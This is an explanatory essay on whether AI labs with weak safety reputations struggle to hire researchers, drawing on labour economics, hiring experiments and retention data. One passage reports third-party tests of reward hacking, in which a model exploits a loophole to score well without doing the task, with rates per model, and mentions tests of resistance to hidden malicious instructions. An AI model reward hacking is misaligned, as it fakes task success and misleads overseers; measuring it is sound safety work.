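# Do AI labs with weak safety reputations pay a price in hiring?

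## The claim that careless labs lose researchers

AI labs are companies that build large general-purpose AI models and compete for the few researchers who know how to train them. The best-known Western labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Labs differ in how they treat the risks of their systems, which range from criminal misuse to people losing control of very capable AI. A lab's safety reputation is how seriously potential employees believe it takes those risks.

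Some people in and around the industry claim that a poor safety reputation makes it harder for a lab to hire and keep staff, and that staff are so scarce that this will force careless labs to improve. If this talent-discipline argument is right, the labour market does part of a regulator's job. If it is wrong, a lab can neglect safety and still hire more or less whom it likes. It may also be only partly right, with a minority of researchers avoiding careless labs while other hiring continues as before.

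The argument runs through five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Few people can build frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Pay offers test this, because employers bid up what is scarce.
2. Some of those people are safety-minded, meaning that they would give up pay or a job to avoid a lab they consider careless. Hiring experiments, surveys and accounts of declined offers can test it.
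3. They can change employer easily. Records of job moves show how often they do, and the terms of their pay show what it costs them.
4. A careless lab therefore loses them, or never gets them. Job moves and pay matter here too, along with the record of labs that recruited despite weak reputations: Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies.
5. The loss hurts enough that the lab changes its conduct. Resignations and open letters bear on this, but only together with what the lab did next.

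Whether careless labs struggle to hire depends largely on how many researchers care about safety. If one in twenty do, a lab that needs a tenth of the pool can hire entirely from the others without noticing the loss. Its ability to fill its posts depends on the marginal hire, the last person it must persuade to join, who may not care about safety at all. Even if a lab does lose researchers, it may not change its conduct, because those who leave over safety are no longer there to object, and the colleagues who remain may be content with how things are.

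### Who makes the argument

The business press took up the idea in May 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic. Leike had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control future AI systems, and said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a Fortune column, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) inferred that a lab's demonstrated commitment to safety "may become an increasingly important factor" in competing for staff, and named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far.

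Leike's case is weak evidence for the claim. He was a safety researcher, the group one would expect to care most, and Lazzaro describes his new job as almost identical to the old one. Lazzaro also says that OpenAI never gave his team the resources it had promised, a reason to leave that any scientist would recognise. Of engineers who do not work on safety, Lazzaro writes only that they "might also think twice". After the team's two leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded it, which counts against the argument that losing talent disciplines labs.

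Anthropic has the most to gain if people believe the argument. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which labs compete to build safer systems rather than to release products first. He told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was the first lab to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and that it did so to set an example for others. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), a blog essay based on a dozen of Amodei's interviews, includes recruiting in its reconstruction of the strategy. In its account, a lab at the frontier can publish its practices, hire the best alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems follow intended goals) and win credibility with governments, and rivals who see the practices work will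 copy them.

Some of Anthropic's reputation rests on sacrifices. By Amodei's own account, given to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to start a race. Dubach gives more weight to November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered Amodei the top job there and he declined. But the reputation also benefits the company. The State of AI, a news site, describes Anthropic's warnings about existential risk as product differentiation, and says they helped to attract Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined in 2026 because of the company's safety reputation and resigned the same year.

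By October 2026, an OpenAI investor was arguing that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top research talent, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Curi does not name the investor, who has a financial stake in the company under discussion and offers no figures. The article is mostly about researchers who stay and argue with their employers rather than leave, although the threat of leaving may be why their employers listen.

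### The sceptics

Dubach doubts that the copying happened as Amodei describes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resemble Anthropic's policy, but all three labs faced similar regulatory pressure and may have arrived at similar documents separately. Dubach suggests comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread between labs, and judges that the evidence up to May 2026 points to capabilities spreading faster.

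A more likely case of one lab copying another came later that year. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the lab, and OpenAI then agreed to some form of the same thing, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. This happened during what Curi calls a safety crisis across the industry, so recruiting may have had nothing to do with it.

Other critics, several of them from the AI safety community, worry about the labs that gain the researchers. Anthropic's founders included people who had led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. When they left over safety, these critics say, they added another strong competitor to the race, and every conscientious engineer who has followed them has made that competitor stronger. The company meanwhile moved from internal research towards selling models to businesses and the military. In these critics' view, safety-minded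 researchers have gathered at one lab but have not made it safe.

Recent events give the critics some support. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow frontier AI development on its own. On the other side, Dubach recounts how Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the US Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. Both the critics and Amodei face the difficulty that nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved with staff who cared less about safety.

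### What a penalty would look like

A hiring penalty is whatever a lab bears in recruiting because of its safety reputation. It can take four forms:

- Higher pay. The lab must offer more than a better-regarded rival would to get the same person. Economists call the extra a compensating differential, pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job.
- Refused offers. Candidates say no, and the lab's offer acceptance rate (the share of its offers that people accept) falls.
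- Departures. Staff leave sooner or in larger numbers.
- Weaker recruits. The lab fills its posts at the usual pay, with less able people.

The hiring penalty for a weak safety reputation is easy to miss because a lab can swap one form of it for another. A rich company can raise its offers until almost nobody refuses, which gives it a healthy acceptance rate but an enormous wage bill. Weaker recruits are the hardest form to detect from outside, since no lab publishes a measure of how good its new researchers are.

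The way labs pay researchers also slows their movement between employers, which the talent-discipline argument needs to be easy. A package usually combines a salary with a grant of shares, and for senior people the shares can be worth far more than the salary. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, over a period that is commonly four years in technology companies, often with nothing in the first twelve months. If a grant of $4 million vests evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after eighteen months keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million. A rival who wants that researcher will probably have to make up the difference. The most sought-after people can negotiate better terms. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among their perks, and puts the top packages of 2025 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Lazzaro's figure for experienced researchers a year earlier was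 as high as $10 million.

Shares also tie a researcher's wealth to the employer's valuation. By Dubach's figures, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, so a grant made at the first price roughly doubled in value in five months, before allowing for newly issued shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company was nearing $1 trillion later in 2026. Anyone employed there through that rise had a strong reason to stay that had nothing to do with safety, which complicates every comparison of how long labs keep their staff. A stock-market listing would make it easier to leave, because researchers could sell their vested shares and live on the money after resigning. Anthropic took the formal step towards a listing in October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

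### Measuring a safety reputation

Testing the argument requires a measure of reputation that is not based on hiring. Otherwise a lab that loses staff has a bad reputation by definition, and no evidence could disprove the claim.

The most detailed public stand-in is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Most of it came from public documents, and five labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The table also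 gives the governance grade, because that domain covers how a lab treats employees who report safety concerns.

| Lab | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
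| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The grades of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs in Lazzaro's story, differ by 0.38 points, compared with 2.01 points between Anthropic and xAI. If researchers saw the labs as the graders do, the clearest hiring penalty should be at xAI and the Chinese companies, with Meta somewhere in the middle.

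The grades have limits, and the Future of Life Institute admits several of them. Its reviewers cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and they struggle to tell a secretive lab from a careless one. The method may also undervalue safety culture, which probably matters most to a prospective employee. Two indicators reward a lab for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence development for now, and many researchers would count neither as a sign of care. The institute says the Chinese labs' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The institute is also trying to influence the labs, since its two-page summary gives "reputational pressure" as a purpose of the grading.

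Labs rank differently when the test is how their models behave rather than what their policies are. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs such tests, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's two leading models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's model therefore did worse than xAI's, although Google DeepMind ranks third on the Index and xAI got an F. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 models did best on a separate test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads.

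Researchers may judge the labs differently from the graders, but nobody appears to have published a survey that asks them to rate each lab. They have information that graders lack, from former colleagues and conference gossip, including whether a safety team got the computing power it was promised. They may also care about different things. A candidate who objects to military work might mark Anthropic down sharply, as some of the Index's own reviewers did over its "questionable military engagements", and still find its overall grade the best available.

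Labs' safety reputations also change, and not always when their grades do. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic stayed at C+, although it had dropped its pause pledge in between and the institute was urging it to reverse that decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments, which the reviewers also found at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two months later Coxon resigned and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, and Curi reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

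## What economic theory and hiring experiments predict

Economists have long asked whether employers must pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, traces the question to Adam Smith, who observed that public hangmen earned higher wages for their obnoxious work. Sherwin Rosen turned the idea into a formal theory of equalizing differences, in which workers sell their labour and buy the conditions of the job at the same time. The wage is the net price of both, including any extra pay for bad conditions, called a compensating differential. For a safety-minded researcher, a lab's carelessness about safety is one of the job's conditions.

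### The last person hired sets the premium

Rosen's simplest model, from 1986, has two kinds of job, clean and dirty. The workers are equally productive and differ only in how much they mind the dirt. Each worker has a Z, the extra pay that would make the dirty job as attractive as the clean one. Dirty employers offer a premium, Δw, on top of the clean wage. Workers whose Z is below Δw take dirty jobs, and everyone else takes a clean one. The premium adjusts until the number of workers willing to take dirty jobs equals the number of those jobs.

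At that point the premium equals the Z of the marginal hire. Even if most workers detest dirt, the premium will be small if there are few dirty jobs and enough people who hardly mind dirt to fill them. In the model, the workers who mind least also end up with the employers who would find it most expensive to clean up. *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* (Rosen, 1996) presents the theory as a matter of assigning workers to jobs by taste.

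The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose there are N equally skilled researchers, of whom a share s are safety-minded and the rest are indifferent to how a lab treats risk. A lab with a weak safety reputation needs H researchers and otherwise offers what its rivals offer. If H is at most (1 − s)N, the lab can fill every post with indifferent researchers and pay no premium. If H is larger, it must also hire H − (1 − s)N safety-minded researchers and pay them enough extra to offset their distaste for working there.

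The table is based on a hypothetical pool of 1,000 researchers, 20% of whom are safety-minded and would each want an extra $1 million a year to work at the careless lab. It shows how much their reluctance would cost the lab each year if it needed 300 people, and if it needed 900. The last row uses the same calculation for a single specialism, with 50 alignment researchers, 80% of whom are safety-minded.

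| The lab needs | Indifferent researchers | Safety-minded researchers it must win | Extra cost, individual offers | Extra cost, equal pay for all hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 800 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 800 | 100 | $100 million | $900 million |
| 20 of 50 alignment researchers | 10 | 10 | $10 million | $20 million |

The lab that needs 300 people can hire them at ordinary pay, even though a fifth of the profession would avoid it at that pay. If it also wants 20 alignment researchers, its reputation makes hiring harder only for that role. It can raise pay for them, leave ten posts empty or do without the team. OpenAI's choice to disband its superalignment team suggests that a lab may find it easiest to do without the team, and so lose the work that would make it safer.

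For the lab that needs 900 people, the cost depends on whether it can tell which candidates mind its safety reputation. If it could, it would pay the extra $1 million only to the 100 people who insist on it. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on a model of imperfect competition between employers, assumes that employers cannot see individual tastes and so cannot tailor pay to them. Workers who would have come for less keep the difference, which economists call a rent. In the example, the 800 researchers who are indifferent to the lab's reputation would collect $800 million a year in rent. AI labs probably fall between the two cases. They negotiate with senior people individually, as Meta did in its 2025 hiring campaign, but candidates have an incentive to claim a distaste they do not feel.

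In Rosen's model, employers also compare the premium with the cost of better conditions, and improve conditions if that is cheaper. Suppose taking safety seriously would cost the lab $200 million a year in delayed products. The lab that needs 900 people would reform if it had to pay everyone the same, because reform would save it $900 million in premiums. If it could make individual offers, reform would save it only $100 million, and it would stay careless. The lab that needs 300 people has no hiring reason to reform in either case.

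Several careless labs can face a penalty that none of them would face alone. If three such labs each need 300 people and only 800 researchers are indifferent to safety, the labs would bid against one another, and the indifferent researchers could hold out for as much pay as the safety-minded ones demand. H should therefore be the combined headcount of every lab that researchers regard as careless, compared with the number of researchers who do not mind. The penalty could shrink, however, if researchers regard every lab as careless, because a safety-minded researcher's only alternative would be to leave the industry.

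Dividing people into the safety-minded and the indifferent also makes the premium jump from nothing to $1 million, which is unrealistic. Rosen worked through a case in which distaste follows a bell curve. The share of workers who accept the dirty job is then

share = Φ((Δw − Z̄) / σ)

where Z̄ is the average distaste, σ is its standard deviation (how widely people differ) and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. To compare this with the example, give the 1,000 researchers the same average distaste, $200,000, and the same standard deviation, $400,000. A lab that needs 300 people still pays roughly nothing. A lab that needs 900 must offer each of them about $713,000 extra, if it pays them all alike. The largest change is in the middle. A lab that needs 500 people would pay no premium if researchers were either safety-minded or indifferent, but under the bell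 curve it pays $200,000 a head, or $100 million a year. A mid-sized employer therefore needs to know how much the mildly uneasy mind, as well as how many people feel strongly (a matter for surveys and open letters).

The bell curve also includes people whose distaste is negative, meaning they would accept less money to work at the careless lab. Some engineers may well feel this way because they find safety reviews tiresome or think the risks are exaggerated.

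Rosen's theory also assumes that workers know the conditions they are accepting. Researchers outside a lab cannot see how it handles risk, so they have to go by its reputation. As a result, a careful lab with a bad reputation has to pay a wage premium that a careless lab with a good reputation avoids.

### What headcount misses

AI researchers are not interchangeable, although the example treats them as if they were. If a project depends on one particular person, that person is the marginal hire, even if 800 others would have come. If a lab's plans need five named researchers, drawn at random from a pool in which 20% are safety-minded, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them is safety-minded. Labs that pursue a few stars are therefore more exposed to a hiring penalty than their size suggests, though even very high pay for five people may be small compared with the cost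 of the computers they use.

Researchers also follow colleagues, so they may join or stay away in groups, but this does not always make hiring more expensive. Suppose that each of the 200 safety-minded researchers has one close collaborator who is indifferent to the lab's reputation but will not join a lab that the other refuses. The lab's pool of willing recruits then drops from 800 to 600, and a lab that needs 700 people must win over some of the safety-minded. But each one who accepts an offer also brings in a collaborator, which halves the cost per hire of winning them over.

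A lab can also fill all its posts but hire less able people. Suppose that half of the 100 best researchers are safety-minded, compared with 20% of the whole pool. The lab that needs 300 people can still hire them all at ordinary pay. But if it draws at random from the 800 indifferent researchers, it gets about 19 of the best, compared with 30 if nobody cared about its reputation. If talent and concern about safety were unrelated, it would still get 30. The loss therefore depends on whether the best researchers care more about safety than their colleagues do, and experiments in other industries offer some evidence on this.

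### Why wage comparisons rarely show the premium

Economists spent years comparing wages to test whether dangerous and tiring jobs pay more, with poor results, so comparing what careful and careless employers pay may not reveal a hiring penalty. In 1977, Robert Lucas matched workers' earnings to official descriptions of their occupations and found that repetitive work paid more, as the theory predicts, but that physically demanding work generally paid less. In 1980, Charles Brown reviewed such studies and found "an uncomfortable number of exceptions" to the theory.

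Differences in ability were the obvious explanation for why worse jobs often don't pay more. Rosen's 1986 explanation, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, was that abler workers, who can earn more, "spend" some of it on better working conditions, which is why the worst jobs tend to pay badly. Brown tried to remove the problem by following the same young men as they changed jobs, but many of his estimates still had the wrong sign. Williams lists possible reasons, including crude measures of working conditions, unmeasured features of jobs, and people moving because their abilities had changed. Some workers may also like what economists assume they dislike.

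The theory did better when working conditions changed for reasons unrelated to individual workers. In the 1910s, American states began to require compensation for workplace accidents. Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor compared wages before and after this change in coal mining, lumber milling and the unionized building trades. Wages in the mines and lumber mills fell by an amount consistent with workers paying for the whole expected benefit, while wages in the unionized trades fell much less. So workers do accept lower pay for better conditions, but this is hard to detect in ordinary wage records.

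Lang and Majumdar study labour markets that do not clear, where people must search for jobs and may not find them. In such markets, pay need not rise with a job's unpleasantness. So equal pay at a careful lab and a careless one would not prove that researchers don't care which they work for. Higher pay at the careful lab would not prove this either if that lab attracts abler people.

### Experiments on an employer's reputation

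Randomized experiments avoid the ability problem because job seekers are randomly assigned to hear something good about the employer. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry business in the United States and varied the pay and job description they sent to job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by about 25%, roughly as much as a 36% pay increase. The workers it attracted were also more productive. However, applying takes little effort, and many applicants for temporary data entry have no better offer to turn down.

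The pay that workers demand is a more direct measure of what a reputation costs an employer. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. She recruited 500 Americans and kept 434 after removing careless and duplicate responses. Some read about the company's charitable giving while they waited to learn if they qualified for a one-minute task, and a control group read nothing about it. All then stated which payments between nothing and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano drew the actual payment at random and gave the task only to those who had agreed to that amount, so nobody gained by overstating the pay they required.

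The control group wanted 15.8 cents on average, and workers who saw the message wanted 14.0 cents, or 11% less. The evidence is weak, since the difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The response was strongest among workers with a perfect approval rating from past employers. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than their peers, and the message removed 6 of those 7 cents. If AI researchers behaved the same way, a careless lab would still fill its jobs, but with less able people. However, the control group contained only about 23 people with a perfect rating, too few for a firm conclusion.

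In a second experiment, Burbano used a real start-up hiring on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers where a typical job pays hundreds of dollars. Workers who learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% lower for the same job, and the most qualified workers responded slightly more strongly. Because the two estimates, 11% and 44%, are so far apart, neither is a reliable guide to the size of the effect in another market.

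Burbano also asked why people would accept lower pay, and the survey answers pointed to self-interest more than altruism. Workers seem to have read the charity message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. If researchers reason like this about safety, the talent-discipline argument gains some force, because even people who never think about catastrophic risk might avoid a lab that breaks its promises. But it also loses some force, because a senior AI researcher can ask former colleagues how the lab treats its people, while an anonymous online worker knows nothing else about the employer.

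Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023), in *Polarizing Corporations*, studied a much broader group of workers in an experiment with Catho, the largest job-matching platform in Latin America. Brazilian job seekers rated job postings they knew were invented. The researchers randomly varied the pay, the benefits and what each posting disclosed about the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because Catho used their ratings to pick real vacancies for them. Colonnelli notes that a seven-point scale also records how people feel about jobs they would not choose, which a yes-or-no answer would miss.

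Job seekers valued a good ESG signal at about 10% of average wages, as much as a private pension plan and about 60% as much as the option to work from home. In the model that Colonnelli and colleagues fitted to their results, skilled workers valued ESG as much as a 16% pay rise, and unskilled workers as much as a rise of just over 1%. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people, and did not differ by age or gender.

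The effect on AI researchers may be smaller than their high level of education suggests. Environmental practices and an outside certificate influenced people most, while good governance had no statistically significant effect on average. Much of what makes a lab safe is governance, including who can stop a release, who hears complaints, and whether the lab keeps its pledges under commercial pressure. The strong response to the certificate suggests that an independent seal of approval might sway candidates more than a lab's own policy documents would.

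*ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, a 2025 follow-up to the Brazilian study, reports that opinion on ESG varied more between social groups than opinion on any other benefit. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) used data on job moves to study employers in general, and found that workers agree about which firms pay most but disagree about which they would like to work for. Different types of worker also make systematically different moves. One would expect these patterns if labs with different reputations attracted different people, with no shortage at any of them.

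### Scientists who pay to do science

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by Scott Stern, is the best attempt to put a dollar value on a job preference among highly trained researchers, though it did not use random assignment. Many scientists receive several job offers before accepting one, so Stern collected the competing offers made to postdoctoral biologists and asked whether employers who let staff take part in science, as academics do, offered less money.

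Comparing offers to the same person avoids the problem that undermined the wage studies. Suppose a careful lab offers a famous researcher $2 million and a lesser-known one $1 million, while a careless lab offers them $2.4 million and $1.3 million. The famous researcher joins the careful lab and the other joins the careless lab. Anyone who saw only the accepted jobs would conclude that careful labs pay $700,000 more. The full sets of offers show that the careless lab bid $400,000 more for the famous researcher and $300,000 more for the other.

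Stern found that jobs with more science paid less, even when he looked only at nonacademic offers. The pattern appeared when he compared offers made to the same person but not when he compared different people, presumably because the best biologists were offered both more money and more freedom. His study is good evidence that people with doctorates and real alternatives will give up income for work they find worthwhile.

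AI labs could be studied in the same way if researchers shared their competing offers, but the results would be hard to interpret. Much of the pay is in shares, whose value depends on guesses about the company's future. With only a handful of leading labs, it would also be hard to separate the effect of a lab's safety reputation from that of its computing power, colleagues and prospects. If researchers accepted less pay from Anthropic than from Meta, a Stern-style comparison could not show how much of the difference was due to safety.

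### From pennies to millions

No percentage from these studies transfers directly to someone who earns millions. If the 16% figure for skilled Brazilians held for a researcher on $2 million a year, a good record would be worth $320,000 a year, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Rosen's point about high earners suggests the figure could be larger. Someone who already has $20 million gives up little comfort by refusing another million, so distaste that took a few cents to overcome on Mechanical Turk might be very expensive for a lab.

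The nature of the work supports the same conclusion. Burbano separates the meaning people get from the task itself ("in working") from the meaning they get from their employer ("at work"). Her image-labellers did the same task whether or not the company gave to charity, so the donations could change only the second kind. A researcher who joined a lab they thought reckless would be helping to build the thing that worries them, which ought to matter more than a donation does.

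There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The people most opposed to building powerful AI may have stayed in universities or gone into other fields, and so never applied to AI labs. People with ambitious plans may value computing power so highly that safety rarely decides which job they take. And few people object to a charity programme, whereas researchers disagree about whether AI is dangerous and whether a given safety policy reduces the danger.

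### The experiment that would settle the price

None of the experiments above recruited AI researchers, but Colonnelli and colleagues' method could be adapted to them fairly easily. Each researcher would see pairs of imaginary job offers and choose one from each pair. The designer would randomly vary the pay, the computing budget, the freedom to publish, the team and the lab's safety record. The offers would have to describe the safety record concretely, for instance by stating whether the lab lets outside evaluators test its models before release and whether it has kept its past commitments. They would leave out lab names, because researchers would also respond to everything else they associate with the company.

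Suppose that the choices fit a standard model in which each feature adds to an offer's utility, a score for how attractive it is. If a strong safety record adds 0.3 and each extra $100,000 of yearly pay adds 0.1, the record is worth

(0.3 / 0.1) × $100,000 = $300,000 a year.

In the most common version of such a model, about 57% of people would choose the lab with the strong safety record if the two offers were otherwise identical. If the lab with the weak record offered $300,000 more, the split would be 50–50. The calculation assumes that every extra $100,000 matters equally, which is doubtful for people with very different incomes, so the designer should also test whether each extra dollar matters less as pay rises.

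The hiring penalty depends on how much valuations vary between researchers, as well as on their average. If every researcher valued a strong safety record at $300,000, a careless lab would pay that much extra for each hire. If 20% valued it at $1.5 million and the rest at nothing, the average would be the same, but a lab that needed 300 people out of 1,000 could hire them from the 800 who place no value on it and pay no premium. The study would therefore need enough answers from each person to estimate how widely valuations vary, and enough people in each specialism to see whether alignment researchers differ from the engineers who train models.

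In explaining why she used real jobs, Burbano notes that people's answers to hypothetical questions do not always match what they do when something is at stake, especially where doing good is concerned. A researcher who turns down $1 million on a form gives up no money. A recruitment agency could reduce this problem by using each researcher's answers to choose which real vacancies to send them, as Catho did. It should also invite people to a study of job offers without mentioning safety, because those who care most about safety would be the most likely to volunteer for a study of it.

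## What job-move and pay data show

Career records show where researchers went to work, while a survey using hypothetical job offers would show what they say they want. Investors and data companies compile these records from public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. People who claim that talent flows towards careful labs usually cite this data.

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database covering the careers of more than 650 million people. The firm uses the database to advise the start-ups it backs, and its free reports also serve as advertising.

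### Who stays for two years

SignalFire looked at people hired at least two years earlier and calculated the share who had stayed at each company for two years. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Fortune (2025) described the 80% as the rate "for employees hired over the last two years", a different measure that would include people who had joined a month earlier and had hardly had time to leave. SignalFire's report came out in May 2025, so its figure covers people who had joined by spring 2023 at the latest. Anthropic was then a small company, and most of these people had accepted their jobs before the public could use Claude. They may have cared more about the company's mission than those who joined after it became famous.

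The small numbers also make it hard to tell whether Anthropic's retention rate is higher than DeepMind's. If Anthropic's group had 150 people, a hypothetical figure, then 120 of them stayed, and three more departures would have lowered its rate to DeepMind's. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much harder to attribute to chance.

Meta's figure covers the whole company, including its advertising and Instagram staff. Meta also laid off thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023, and LinkedIn profiles don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job. DeepMind's figure may partly reflect the strict non-compete agreements Fortune mentions, which bar people from joining a rival for a set time. English courts can enforce these agreements but California law makes them void, so they may keep people from leaving DeepMind, which is based in London, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

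For comparison, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at established technology companies stayed for four years, down from nearly 59% in 2015. If people leave at a steady rate, about 72% stay for two years. Anthropic and DeepMind had somewhat higher retention than this, and OpenAI somewhat lower.

SignalFire's retention data don't cover the labs with the weakest safety reputations. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because neither had operated throughout 2023 and 2024, and Meta's AI unit because it has no LinkedIn page of its own. SignalFire (2026), published a year later, gives no retention rates for individual labs. It pools six labs, including xAI, to describe what kinds of staff they employ. About 9.2% work in human resources or recruiting, a higher share than at the large technology companies. Separate figures for each lab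 would have been useful, since a lab that candidates avoid would presumably need more recruiters per hire.

SignalFire, the source of the best-known statistic in this debate, attributes Anthropic's lead to its culture. It cites researchers' autonomy, flexible working, career paths that do not force people into management, and Claude's popularity among engineers, but does not mention safety. This explanation is an investor's interpretation, not a survey result.

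### Engineers hired for each one lost

SignalFire's August 2025 report used another measure, the number of engineers a company hires for each one who leaves. In its text, SignalFire gives only a range, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. Tech Today's *SignalFire* credits the more precise ratios in circulation, 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google, to SignalFire by way of the Wall Street Journal. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives a matching figure of two for Meta over the previous year, and warns that the start-ups' small headcounts and short histories make their retention hard to assess.

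This ratio depends heavily on growth. If a company's headcount grows by a share g in a year, and a share a of its staff leave, then

hires per leaver = (g + a) / a = 1 + g/a.

A lab's ratio of hires to departures depends partly on how fast it is growing. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff a year, and one doubles in size while the other grows by 10%, the first hires 11 people for every leaver and the second hires two. Their employees are equally likely to leave, and the ratios differ only because one lab had the money and the desire to expand. *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025* (Walker, 2025) reports that financial technology start-ups hired 4.2 people for each one who left in the first half of 2021. That was a better ratio than Anthropic's 2.68, and it reflected a hiring boom.

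Later figures are very different. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Zeki counted 22 arrivals for each departure at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is about eight times SignalFire's. Both firms used public information and their periods probably overlap, but they count different people. SignalFire counts people with standard engineering titles, such as software or data engineer, while Zeki includes research scientists and "members of technical staff", the title that several AI labs give to almost everyone who builds models. A small change in whom either firm counts could change its figure a lot. Both still put the three companies in the same order, which is some evidence that the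 order is real.

Zeki's growth rates can be used to estimate how much of that ranking is due to growth. By its count, Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and Google DeepMind's by 27%. Putting the first two rates into the formula with the 2025 ratios implies that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's leave in a year, as a share of headcount at the start of the year. The estimate is crude because it combines an average over several years with ratios for one year. Still, the threefold difference suggests that Anthropic was better than OpenAI at keeping people, as well as growing faster.

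### Eight to one

SignalFire reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Growth can produce such ratios even when nobody prefers one lab to the other, though people often read them as judgments of the labs' merits.

Suppose a large lab and a small one recruit at random from the same pool of 20,000 engineers, which includes each other's staff. The numbers in this table are invented.

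| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the start of the year | 3,000 | 500 |
| Engineers hired during the year | 600 | 800 |
| Hires as a share of headcount | 20% | 160% |
| Hires who came from the other lab | 15 | 120 |
| Chance that one of its engineers moves to the other lab | 4% | 3% |

The small lab's 800 recruits include 120 from the large lab, because the large lab employs 15% of the pool. The large lab's 600 recruits include 15 from the small one, which employs 2.5%. The flow ratio, moves in one direction divided by moves in the other, is therefore 8 to 1, although no engineer in the example cares where they work. In general, when engineers have no preference,

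flow ratio = (small lab's hires / its headcount) / (large lab's hires / its headcount),

which here is 160% divided by 20%.

The wording matters because, in the last row of the table, an engineer at the large lab was only 1.33 times as likely to switch as an engineer at the small one. If "eight times more likely" refers to each engineer's chance of moving, the preference for Anthropic was very strong, but if it refers to the number of moves, growth may account for much of the difference.

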